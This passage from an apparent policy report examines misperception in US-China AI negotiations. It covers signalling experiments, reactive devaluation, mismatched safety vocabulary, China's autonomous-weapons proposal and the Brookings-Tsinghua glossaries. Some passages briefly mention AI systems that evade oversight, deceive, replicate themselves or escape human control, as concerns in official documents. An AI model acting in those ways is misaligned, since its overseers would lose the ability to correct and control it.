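Real signals also often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell from history which one the receiver believed. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported that the United States had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek classes this as a reducible cost, since the preparation would have reduced the harm to Americans if war came. The report reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. But Khrushchev had also learned that American forces were on a higher alert, and that an American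 journalist had told Soviet agents that an invasion was close. Historians cannot test whether he would still have written the letter without the hospital report. Experimenters can run that kind of test with an invented crisis, but an invented crisis is much simpler than a real one.

### What the receiver already believes

Quek used unnamed countries so that respondents would have no prior opinions about them. American and Chinese officials already have many opinions about each other, and other experiments show that such opinions affect which signals people believe.

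*Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) surveyed a representative sample of the American public. Respondents readily took another state's aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but doubted the sincerity of conciliatory ones. Kim calls this a negativity bias. Some of the asymmetry may be reasonable, since a hostile state has good reason to pretend to be friendly, and only suspicion beyond what this justifies would be bias.

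If American officials reason the same way, a Chinese concession on testing would improve their opinion of China less than an intrusion by a Chinese AI agent would damage it. Kim studied only Americans, so the results do not show whether Chinese people are more or less prone to the bias.

The experiments closest to an arms-control offer concern the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments to see how members of the American public interpreted costly signals of reassurance from Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook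 and dismiss information that does not. If they are right, how costly a signal seems depends partly on the observer.

Opinions can also move apart without any such bias. In the earlier calculation, 95% of sincere rivals and 20% of insincere ones would make the pledge backed by activity logs. An official who begins with a 50% belief in the rival's sincerity should therefore raise it to 83% after seeing the pledge, and one who begins at 10% should raise it to 35%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 48, although both follow Bayes' rule and agree about the facts. The case would be different if distrust of the country led the second official to insist that 60% of insincere rivals would also make the pledge. That official's belief would then rise only to 15%. To show motivated scepticism, researchers would have to find that the official thought an identical pledge from a trusted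 country was harder to fake.

Politicians also differ in this way. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs made a threat more believable to them, as they did to the public. But the politicians differed a good deal in how much they believed the signals, depending on their general views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore has to know who will assess the gesture. A concession that would satisfy a Treasury official may fail to persuade a sceptical official at the Pentagon, and the same applies to ministries in Beijing.

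### One proposal under different names

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal just because it comes from an adversary. The psychologist Lee Ross discussed the idea at length in the chapter *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). In the best-known study, from the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Ross and others stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When they attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of respondents said it was favourable to the United States or even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to a group of unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

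The gap between Gorbachev and the analysts is 36 points, out of the 46-point gap between Gorbachev and Reagan. Most of the effect therefore came from marking down the adversary, and relatively little from loyalty to the president. Even so, more than two in five pedestrians who thought the plan was Soviet considered it acceptable in this sense. They had also only just heard the plan described, and judged it without advisers or time to study it.

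Later experiments found the same effect in a conflict where the respondents had much more at stake. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a plan that Israeli negotiators had written, and they rated it lower when they believed it was Palestinian. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when the researchers ascribed it to the other side. Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", also thought that a proposal from their own government, which was dovish at the time, was relatively bad for their people and good for the adversary. People may therefore devalue a proposal from their own leader if they distrust that leader, and an American president who agreed to limits on AI could meet the same reaction in Congress.

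In a third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who wrote it. This question matters for distinguishing misreading a proposal from disliking its source. Suppose a draft says that each government will share "relevant" test results. An American official who thinks an American wrote it may take "relevant" to mean results about dangerous abilities, but suspect a loophole if the draft came from Beijing. If the Chinese drafters also meant dangerous abilities, the official has misread them. An official who understands the clause but dislikes accepting a Chinese draft has not misread it.

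Learning that an opponent likes or dislikes a concession can also change how valuable it seems. In *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction*, Israeli Jews evaluated a concession proposed by Israel differently depending on whether a press report said the opponents had accepted or rejected it. Israel had made the proposal in both cases, so its source could not explain the difference. In an earlier study, Maoz found that people judged a compromise more favourably when news reports presented it as an appeal by American officials than as a Palestinian one. American and Chinese negotiators have fewer neutral parties who could present a compromise, since many candidates depend on one of the two countries for trade or security.

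These experiments don't prove that people who discount an adversary's offer are irrational. An adversary presumably proposes what it thinks will benefit it, and it may know more about the plan than the receiver does. Ross, and later Maoz and colleagues, recognised that the other side's support is therefore useful information when a proposal is hard to value. In the Cold War study, a pedestrian could reasonably suppose that Soviet generals had checked the plan for advantages he would miss. Even the Israelis who rated an Israeli plan lower may have been reasoning well, since the researchers had told them it was Palestinian.

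This defence holds only while it is uncertain whether the proposal is balanced. Suppose an American official thinks a proposed limit on AI models is equally likely to be balanced or to secretly favour China. Suppose also that Beijing would propose the limit 40% of the time if it were balanced and 80% of the time if it favoured China. On learning that the proposal is Chinese, the official should raise the probability of a hidden advantage from 50% to 67%. If the official's technical staff then establish that the limit is balanced, its Chinese origin is no longer evidence of a hidden advantage, and continuing to mark the proposal down for one would be a bias.

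The discount also depends on how much the two sides' interests conflict. If every gain for China were a loss for the United States, China's support for a plan would be a good reason for the United States to refuse it. But both governments would gain from keeping a stolen model away from a criminal gang, so China's support for a plan to do that is little reason to reject it. The label experiments show how much an author's name can matter when people have little other information, but they cannot separate prudence from prejudice because they do not measure how large a discount their respondents could have justified.

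### Comparing Chinese and American respondents

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek surveyed people in China and the United States about each other. A security dilemma arises when a state arms or takes other precautions to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and responds in kind, and neither realises how it looks to the other. The answers in both countries fitted this pattern, especially in China.

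In this experiment, asking people to consider the other side's perspective, a common remedy for misreading, changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. This is possibly because a person who imagines a frightened rival may expect the rival to arm, and so want to arm first. Empathy can therefore correct a misreading of motives and still leave both sides less safe. An American delegate who understands that Beijing fears a permanent American lead in AI might offer reassurance, or might advise tighter controls because they expect a desperate Chinese effort to catch up.

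The stronger result in China does not show that Chinese culture makes people worse at interpreting signals, because the two publics also differ in their news media, their countries' military positions and how freely they answer political questions. People in the weaker country may have sounder reasons to worry about a rival's intentions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare Chinese and American respondents who face equal dangers and have equal information. The survey also measured opinions about foreign policy, which may not match how people bargain.

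The order of concessions also matters to the public in both countries. *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, an undated manuscript, describes survey experiments in China and the United States on a deal to end their trade war. Chinese respondents approved more of their government conceding when the United States agreed to lift sanctions immediately in return. American respondents preferred to keep the sanctions until China had delivered what it promised.

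Negotiators who face these preferences can misjudge each other. If Chinese delegates ask for relief from chip controls before they discuss testing, the Americans may conclude that China does not care about safety. If American delegates insist on seeing the tests first, the Chinese may conclude that Washington never intends to ease the controls. In both cases, the delegation may only be asking for the order its public would accept. If so, the two sides would still disagree about who goes first, but the demand would be poor evidence of bad faith. How much weight to give public opinion also depends on the political system, and a survey cannot measure how far Xi feels bound by it.

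The language of an offer can also affect how people receive it. *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (2022) presents studies in which people felt more hatred and less sympathy when a proposal was in a lingua franca, a shared language between groups with different mother tongues, and so judged the proposal less favourably. The effect may differ when Americans and Chinese talk in English, because only one side is using a foreign language. Governments can also employ interpreters and publish texts in both languages. But the studies suggest that a Chinese official's cool response to an offer in English may be partly a response to the language as well as its terms.

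### From respondents to officials

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, who don't have an official's career or secrets to protect. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) combined 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. It found that scholars had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions, which political scientists have often cited to dismiss experiments on the public. Together with the Knesset study, this is a good reason to think that officials can make the same errors, though it does not show that Chinese officials respond like American or Israeli ones.

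Officials normally make decisions in groups. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and three co-authors ran three large experiments and found that groups were just as prone to reactive devaluation as individuals. Neither putting one member in charge nor having members decide as equals significantly reduced the bias, and diverse groups showed a similar degree of it.

Groups may even hold on to a false belief longer than individuals do. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve. The groups began with higher estimates and changed them less in response to new information. If a delegation's advisers agree before the first session that the other side is stalling, later concessions may sway them less than they would sway one person reading the file alone. This is an extrapolation,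 because the experiment tested judgments of resolve rather than responses to reassurance.

The choice of advisers also matters. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two others examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 for *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024). The more hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely presidents were to choose conflict, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own views. These were real decisions, but because presidents choose their advisers, the study cannot isolate causes as cleanly as an experiment can.

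Officials may also misjudge how much breaking a promise would hurt them at home. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four co-authors compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite and 13,687 other Americans from 2004 to 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, and in a related experiment they underestimated how much people respond to the views of international organisations. A president's advisers might therefore think that nobody at home would mind a broken AI pledge when many voters would, and Chinese officials who doubted the pledge for that reason would be making the same mistake.

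Time is one advantage that officials have over survey respondents. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey, an analysis of Cold War texts and a study of Reagan. They found that intuitive judgments favour retaliation and shows of resolve, while careful thought favours diplomacy. Delegations that prepare for months can think carefully, but an official may have only minutes if a warning arrives at night through the planned incident channel while an AI agent is moving through a power company's network.

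Officials also know far more than respondents about the case in front of them. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), by Brutger, Kertzer and three colleagues, varied the detail in several well-known survey experiments and found that more context weakened the effects. Telling people that a situation was hypothetical made little difference. Delegates in real talks have hundreds of pages of background, so an author's name or a single gesture may matter less to them than it did to pedestrians in the 1980s.

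The pedestrians judged one proposal once, and Quek's survey respondents never learned whether Country X went to war. American and Chinese officials meet repeatedly, so they can compare a pledge with later conduct and may punish a breach by withholding something at the next round. Their intelligence agencies can look for evidence of the other side's intentions, though secret information can be wrong and advisers may fit it to their first impression. Quek's respondents also read the cost of each signal on a screen, whereas a Chinese analyst assessing an American testing centre would have to estimate that cost from budgets and staff numbers.

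## Comparing the documents: how each side frames AI risk, and which terms do not translate

American officials who want to know what Beijing means by "AI safety" can read Chinese standards, company white papers and draft laws, and Chinese officials can do the same with American texts. These texts mostly address companies and regulators at home, so there was less reason than in a negotiation to tailor the wording to foreign readers. They therefore give some independent evidence of what each side usually means by the terms it uses in the talks.

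### The same headings with different contents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. The study excludes international declarations to focus on how each country describes its priorities to a domestic audience.

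The researchers read each document line by line and marked every passage about a risk from AI or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from a CSET database. They found 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of them then independently rated how much the countries overlapped in each category and discussed disagreements until they agreed. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there was some overlap but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

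| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
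| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The moderate overlaps are the most likely source of misreadings, because both countries use the same heading for partly different activities. For example, both want developers to evaluate models before and after release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for tests of how much more a model helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese state-linked think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but initially filed those tests under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. It checked whether a model produced forbidden text, while the American tests were meant to check whether the text would help someone build a weapon. If the two delegations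 agreed to exchange "safety evaluation results", each might think the other had sent the wrong results.

Outside audits could also cause misunderstanding. American companies have promised independent testing, partly because outsiders may find problems that a developer has missed. A white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba recommends a neutral third party for firms that cannot do the evaluation themselves. A Chinese official who sees audits this way could take an American proposal for mandatory outside testing as a slight on Chinese developers' competence.

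Even closely matching passages can have opposed purposes. Documents from both countries call for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, but each country may be guarding against the other's spies. A separate American order expresses concern about investments that could improve the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern". Siddiqui and colleagues sensibly suggest starting with thieves whom both governments fear, such as criminal groups skilled at hacking.

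Their evidence is also lopsided. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. Nearly half of the Chinese passages come from companies, and some of the support for "strong" overlap on consultation comes from nonbinding draft laws written by Chinese scholars. The researchers did not calculate how often their coders agreed. They also acknowledge that the topics on which the documents agree may not be the most useful ones for talks. A standard shows what a regulator asked companies to do, and a government may demand something of its own companies that it would never let a rival inspect.

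*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is an earlier comparison, now mainly of historical interest. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by officials, senior academics and company experts, and found people in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. But they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they describe their method as neither systematic nor comprehensive. Their collection therefore does not show how many people shared these worries or whether either government did.

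Official language has changed since then. The Trump administration began by avoiding the word "safety", and Vice President JD Vance declared that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Chinese language moved the other way. In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues had found some Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of it in the United States. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), warns that AI might become self-aware, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. (CISS is Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.)

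An American or Chinese official who relied on the 2024 studies would therefore have expected the wrong vocabulary. The new vocabulary is also an unreliable guide to intentions, because the administration that disliked the word "safety" later agreed to a dialogue in which, according to Bessent, the two sides would exchange testing practices.

### Trustworthy systems and fair access

Under Biden, the American formula was "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The phrase appeared in the title of his executive order on AI and in a US-led resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in March 2024. The resolution describes such AI systems as reliable, explainable, privacy-preserving and respectful of human rights, among other things. Most of these are properties of an AI system, and its developer can try to improve them.

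China's formula is "beneficial, safe and fair", where "fair" refers largely to relations between countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative defines fairness as letting every country take part in governing AI and share in its benefits, so that "no country should be left behind". As quoted by Wasil and Durgin, it also calls for open-source AI and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and in 2025 China released an action plan on global AI governance.

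American specialists often call a model "fair" if it does not discriminate by race or sex. If a draft communiqué committed both countries to "fair AI", an American might expect tests for bias while a Chinese drafter expected wider access to technology.

China co-sponsored the American resolution, but this does not show that the two governments had the same aims. The text covered sustainable development as well as safety, so each government could support it for its own reasons. Because General Assembly resolutions are not binding, co-sponsorship was also close to cheap talk, in the sense used earlier.

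Chinese scholars have published interpretations of the American framing. In Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, a Tsinghua scholar argues that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions.

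Vance's remark suggests that Xiao describes the rhetoric accurately. Xiao may also be right about who benefits from the American framing, but a framing can benefit companies without being designed to. American scientists and senators who warned of catastrophe in 2023 and 2024 may have believed what they said. The essay shows what a Chinese scholar inferred from the American framing, but it doesn't establish that the inference was wrong.

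Americans have been just as suspicious of the phrase "global governance". In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The 2025 resolution authorised a three-day meeting in 2026 and a summary of the discussion. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

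### Five terms that cause trouble

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and translators do not always choose the same English word. Siddiqui and colleagues call a 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI "Basic Safety Requirements", but Wasil and Durgin call it "Security Requirements". If a Chinese delegate says "we want to cooperate on AI *anquan*" and the interpreter says "AI safety", the Americans may prepare to discuss accidents and dangerous capabilities, when the delegate may also have meant cyberattacks or politically forbidden content.

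The problem is at least as bad when English is translated into Chinese. An American might say "this proposal concerns safety, not security" to reassure the Chinese that no intelligence agency is involved. Translated literally, this becomes "this proposal concerns *anquan*, not *anquan*." A good interpreter would add an explanation, but the American would not know whether it had captured the distinction. The inconsistent translations are well documented, but neither study reports a negotiator who drew a false conclusion from one.

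*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable". In 2022, China told the UN that acceptable autonomous weapons must be usable in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner", using "secure" for *anquan* and "manageable" for *kekong*. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) restates the position in English with "safely" and "controllably". An American who read "this weapon is manageable" might think China was promising proper administration, when it was promising that a person could stop the weapon. There is no sign that this discrepancy misled a government.

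Chinese and American experts have a larger difference over the phrase "human control." In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that people confirm what a weapon does at critical points, such as during target verification and just before a strike. The American experts' definition requires informed decisions about using the weapon, enough information to judge whether the use is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. It does not explicitly require anyone to approve each strike.

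A Chinese reader could therefore misunderstand the sentence "our weapons remain under meaningful human control". US Defense Department policy, which the American glossary quotes, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and it regulates such weapons instead of banning them. So the quoted phrase does not promise that someone will approve every target, although it may sound that way. In 2026, American and Russian delegates removed from a UN draft a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, published by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. The deletion suggests that Washington would not accept the check that the Chinese experts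 treat as part of "meaningful human control".

Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of "loss of control", or *shikong* (失控), according to Li Qiang, a military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua centre's entry on the term in December 2025. Li proposes that control is lost when a system fails to follow human aims, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The American glossary's definition is similar and mentions deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes.

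But Li's entry also includes loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, a category from the Chinese governance framework. Terrorists might obtain this knowledge from a model. Americans usually call this misuse or proliferation, since the AI may be doing what its user asks. If a Chinese official warned that "a terrorist group could cause a loss of control", an American might picture a runaway AI and think the warning far-fetched. The official might only mean that a chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent.

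The English version of Li's entry also mistakenly warns that terrorists may acquire such knowledge "without insufficient management". This reverses the condition in the Chinese text, which refers to a failure to manage the risk effectively. Most readers will guess what the translator meant, but a similar error in an agreement could start an argument about what each government had promised.

"Governance", or *zhili* (治理), covers everything from a company's internal rules to a UN institution. A Chinese statement that "the two countries should strengthen global AI governance" could be a modest call for more meetings, but an American might hear a demand for international authority over American companies. The American would be partly right, because the initiative supports discussing an international institution. The US vote in 2025 therefore looks more like a disagreement about international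 authority than a translation problem.

The American experts define AI "governability" partly as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Chinese experts include that ability in "controllability", which they treat as another name for human control. A literal Chinese translation of "our systems are governable" could lose the reference to an off switch and sound like a claim about regulation.

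### China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons

On 13 April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel had rejected a ban, and the Chinese statement seemed to put a major military power on the other side. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) counted 26 countries in favour of a ban. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted that the delegation had stressed the ban was "limited to use only", which meant countries could still develop, build and stockpile the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

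A few days earlier, China had submitted a paper listing five characteristics of the weapons in question. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the list with small changes. The last column of the table below gives examples of weapons that would lack each characteristic.

| Characteristic | China's wording in 2022 | A weapon that would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | A drone that only jams radios |
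| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | A drone whose operator approves one step of the mission |
| Impossibility of termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | A drone with a working recall command |
| Indiscriminate killing | killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | A missile that attacks only radar stations |
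| Evolution | learning that expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

The 2022 paper suggests a treaty to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics". A swarm that hunted soldiers without human guidance would escape the ban if a commander could recall it. The American definition quoted earlier would count that swarm as an autonomous weapon, because the definition includes systems that an operator can override. Indiscriminate attacks already violate the laws of war, so the proposed treaty would mainly cover weapons that no army could lawfully use as intended. Armies would also have little reason to want a weapon they could not stop or predict.

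The paper says the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, which leaves some doubt about whether a weapon must have all of them. A hopeful reader could take the five as examples, so that a weapon could be unacceptable for some other reason. But the phrase could also mean that a weapon needs all five and perhaps others, which would make the class even smaller. Campaigners who followed the talks, writing in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, understood the five "as a package". The Tsinghua glossary supports this reading, stating that an unacceptable weapon "should meet" the five.

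China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons was already public when it made its announcement in April 2018, and both the campaigners and Kania pointed out the limits of the Chinese position within days. Anyone who saw only the announcement could easily have concluded that Beijing wanted to outlaw autonomous weapons in general, but Kania does not identify any government that was deceived. The United States opposed a ban of any breadth, so a better understanding of China's definition would probably not have produced a treaty.

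Kania uses "strategic ambiguity" to mean vagueness that keeps one government's options open. The phrase does not refer to wording that negotiators deliberately left vague, because they had not agreed on any wording in 2018. Kania suggests that China may have wanted flexibility to develop the weapons while putting pressure on democracies whose voters care more about the issue.

That is possible, and China certainly risked little by supporting the ban. The Geneva talks operate by consensus, so it could expect the United States or Russia to block a treaty. The announcement was therefore poor evidence of restraint. Yet Kania also expects the Chinese military to be wary of weapons that might escape its control, because its command culture is highly centralised. A government with such a military could sincerely want to ban uncontrollable weapons and keep the rest. The 2022 paper openly warns that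 general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. American officials who dismissed the whole position as propaganda may therefore have been mistaken too.

The published record is most consistent with a real disagreement about how much to ban, which the 2018 announcement understated. The delegation's instructions might show whether Beijing meant foreigners to notice the difference. There may also be more than one Chinese position. A 2011 Chinese military dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, so the diplomats and the armed forces may have had different weapons in mind.

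China's later conduct is mixed. In 2023 it abstained in the committee vote on the first General Assembly resolution about these weapons, while the United States supported it. China's *Working paper* (2025) backs further talks in Geneva but does not mention a ban or the five characteristics. In November 2026, according to РБК-Україна's summary of reporting by The Guardian, China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. The United States was willing to seek a consensus statement but not to accept a binding treaty.

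That meeting ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, but left open whether the accord would be legally binding. This wording is more likely to be deliberately ambiguous. The delegations had argued for a week over whether to commit to a treaty, and they could adopt a text only by leaving that question open.

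### Glossaries

The most sustained attempt to deal with these differences is the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, says in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that participants realised early that they lacked shared definitions, which limited how precisely they could understand each other. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions published by their own governments' agencies, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains, and did not look for wording that both could accept.

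Each team published its own glossary in August 2024. In Munich, a year after their first discussion there, the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms and exchanged definitions for nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added nine terms to its glossary in March 2025 and another in January 2026.

Parallel definitions have an advantage over a joint text in avoiding misreadings. If the teams had negotiated a single definition of "meaningful human control", they might have chosen a phrase that each side still understood differently. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese glossary, says the discussion of this term was meant to show how the two countries' technological traditions, security cultures and perceptions of risk shape their views.

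The teams were not trying to agree, so there is no official list of terms they failed to agree on. The published definitions differ most clearly on human control, and on whether leaked weapons knowledge counts as loss of control. The participants also differed over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human mental abilities. The American glossary has no entry for AGI, and Ryan Hass, who moderated the Brookings discussion, had found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all.

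Dong attributes the gap partly to philosophy. She thinks Chinese tradition treats intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience, whereas Western thought leaves more room for a final, complete form of knowledge. This is hard to test, and the Western AI world is also deeply divided. Her colleague Lu Chuanying, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, cites the dispute between the leading researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether large models can lead to AGI. An American delegate who hears a Chinese expert doubt AGI should not assume that the doubt is cultural or a tactic to make American safety concerns look foolish.

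Some definitions may surprise even native speakers. The American glossary defines an existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or the livable environment unusable. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the term in Senate testimony to mean a threat to humanity as a whole. A Chinese official who learned the term from the glossary would expect Americans to use it for disasters that most people would survive.

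The dialogue also produced what may be the best evidence that written definitions helped correct a false belief. According to Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, the teams exchanged memos early on about how AI systems fail. Some people had argued that the other country did not understand these failures and would rush ahead anyway, so their own side might as well cut corners on safety. Meserole says the memos helped participants rebut this argument. His account is an American recollection, and the memos showed only that some experts in both countries understood the technology, not that either military would wait until its systems were safe.

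The glossaries are similarly limited because neither government has adopted them. The Chinese definitions are informed, though, since the working group included retired officers and researchers from military universities. The American team states that official policy will supersede its wording. A delegate in the government dialogue can use "loss of control" in a sense that appears in neither glossary, so the other side will still have to ask what the delegate means.

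## What older US-China negotiations show about procedure and style

Even delegates who agree on their definitions can misjudge how the other side bargains. If Chinese negotiators want to settle principles first, or Americans keep breaking off to consult Washington, the other delegation has to decide whether the behaviour reveals an aim or is routine. American and Chinese diplomats have negotiated since the 1950s, and several Americans have written guides to Chinese habits. There are also detailed accounts from both sides for some of the older talks, but not for the AI talks.

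### What the practitioners reported

Richard Solomon worked on China for the US National Security Council from 1971 to 1976 and later studied his former counterparts for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. His study, *Chinese Negotiating Behavior*, was at first secret because it used the official record of talks with Mao Zedong, Zhou Enlai, Deng Xiaoping and others. A magazine revealed its main points in 1984, and *Peking's Negotiating Style* (Chang, 1985) presented them alongside other American accounts. One was by the political scientist Lucian Pye, who had interviewed American and Japanese businesspeople about trading with China and thought his conclusions also applied to governments.

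*American negotiating behavior* (Solomon and Quinney, 2010) draws on discussions with more than fifty American and foreign negotiators. It describes the American negotiator as a mixture of dealmaker, lawyer, preacher and superpower.

In Solomon's account, Chinese negotiators press for agreement on general principles at the start and invoke them constantly afterwards. An American who regards the principles as a preamble may accept them quickly to reach the details, then dismiss later Chinese complaints as a manoeuvre. A Chinese official may take American impatience with principles as a sign that Washington does not want to be bound by any.

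In August 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to Beijing to discuss diplomatic relations and proposed that some American officials stay in Taiwan under an informal arrangement. Deng Xiaoping called this a retreat from the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 and read out what earlier American leaders had said, though by Vance's account he left out a condition that President Gerald Ford had attached. President Jimmy Carter wanted diplomatic relations but had decided to delay them until Congress approved his Panama Canal treaties. Richard Holbrooke, then an assistant secretary of state, told Chang that he never doubted Washington would back down from Vance's position. Deng was right that the offer was a step back. If he concluded that Carter had lost interest, he was wrong, but he may have complained only to put pressure on Vance.

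Solomon also reported that Chinese officials cultivate sympathetic foreigners through *guanxi*, or personal connections, and through feelings of friendship, obligation or guilt. Americans may mistake a warm banquet for agreement or, having read Solomon, treat every kindness as manipulation. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador from 1999 to 2001, found such connections useful. An aide to President Jiang Zemin warned Prueher that the foreign ministry would not always present his views to Jiang as he would like, and named two men who could. Prueher had tea with each of them, he told The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), and used both channels when a crisis came. Chinese officials, in turn, may cultivate a friendly American who has no power to deliver anything.

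Concessions tend to come late. Solomon found that Chinese negotiators often drag out the bargaining until they think they know how far the other side will go, and then move fast. Americans may mistake the delay for refusal and make a concession to end it. Solomon warned that the Chinese take a series of small compromises as a sign that the Americans have not yet reached their final position.

Firm statements are also hard to interpret. China had often said it would never open an office in Washington while Taiwan had an embassy there. The Nixon administration believed this and was surprised when Beijing agreed to open one in 1973. In 1978 Carter's negotiators did not ask Beijing to promise not to use force against Taiwan, because they took China's firmness to mean it would never agree. They may have misread China, but Chang's sources do not establish what Chinese leaders would have accepted.

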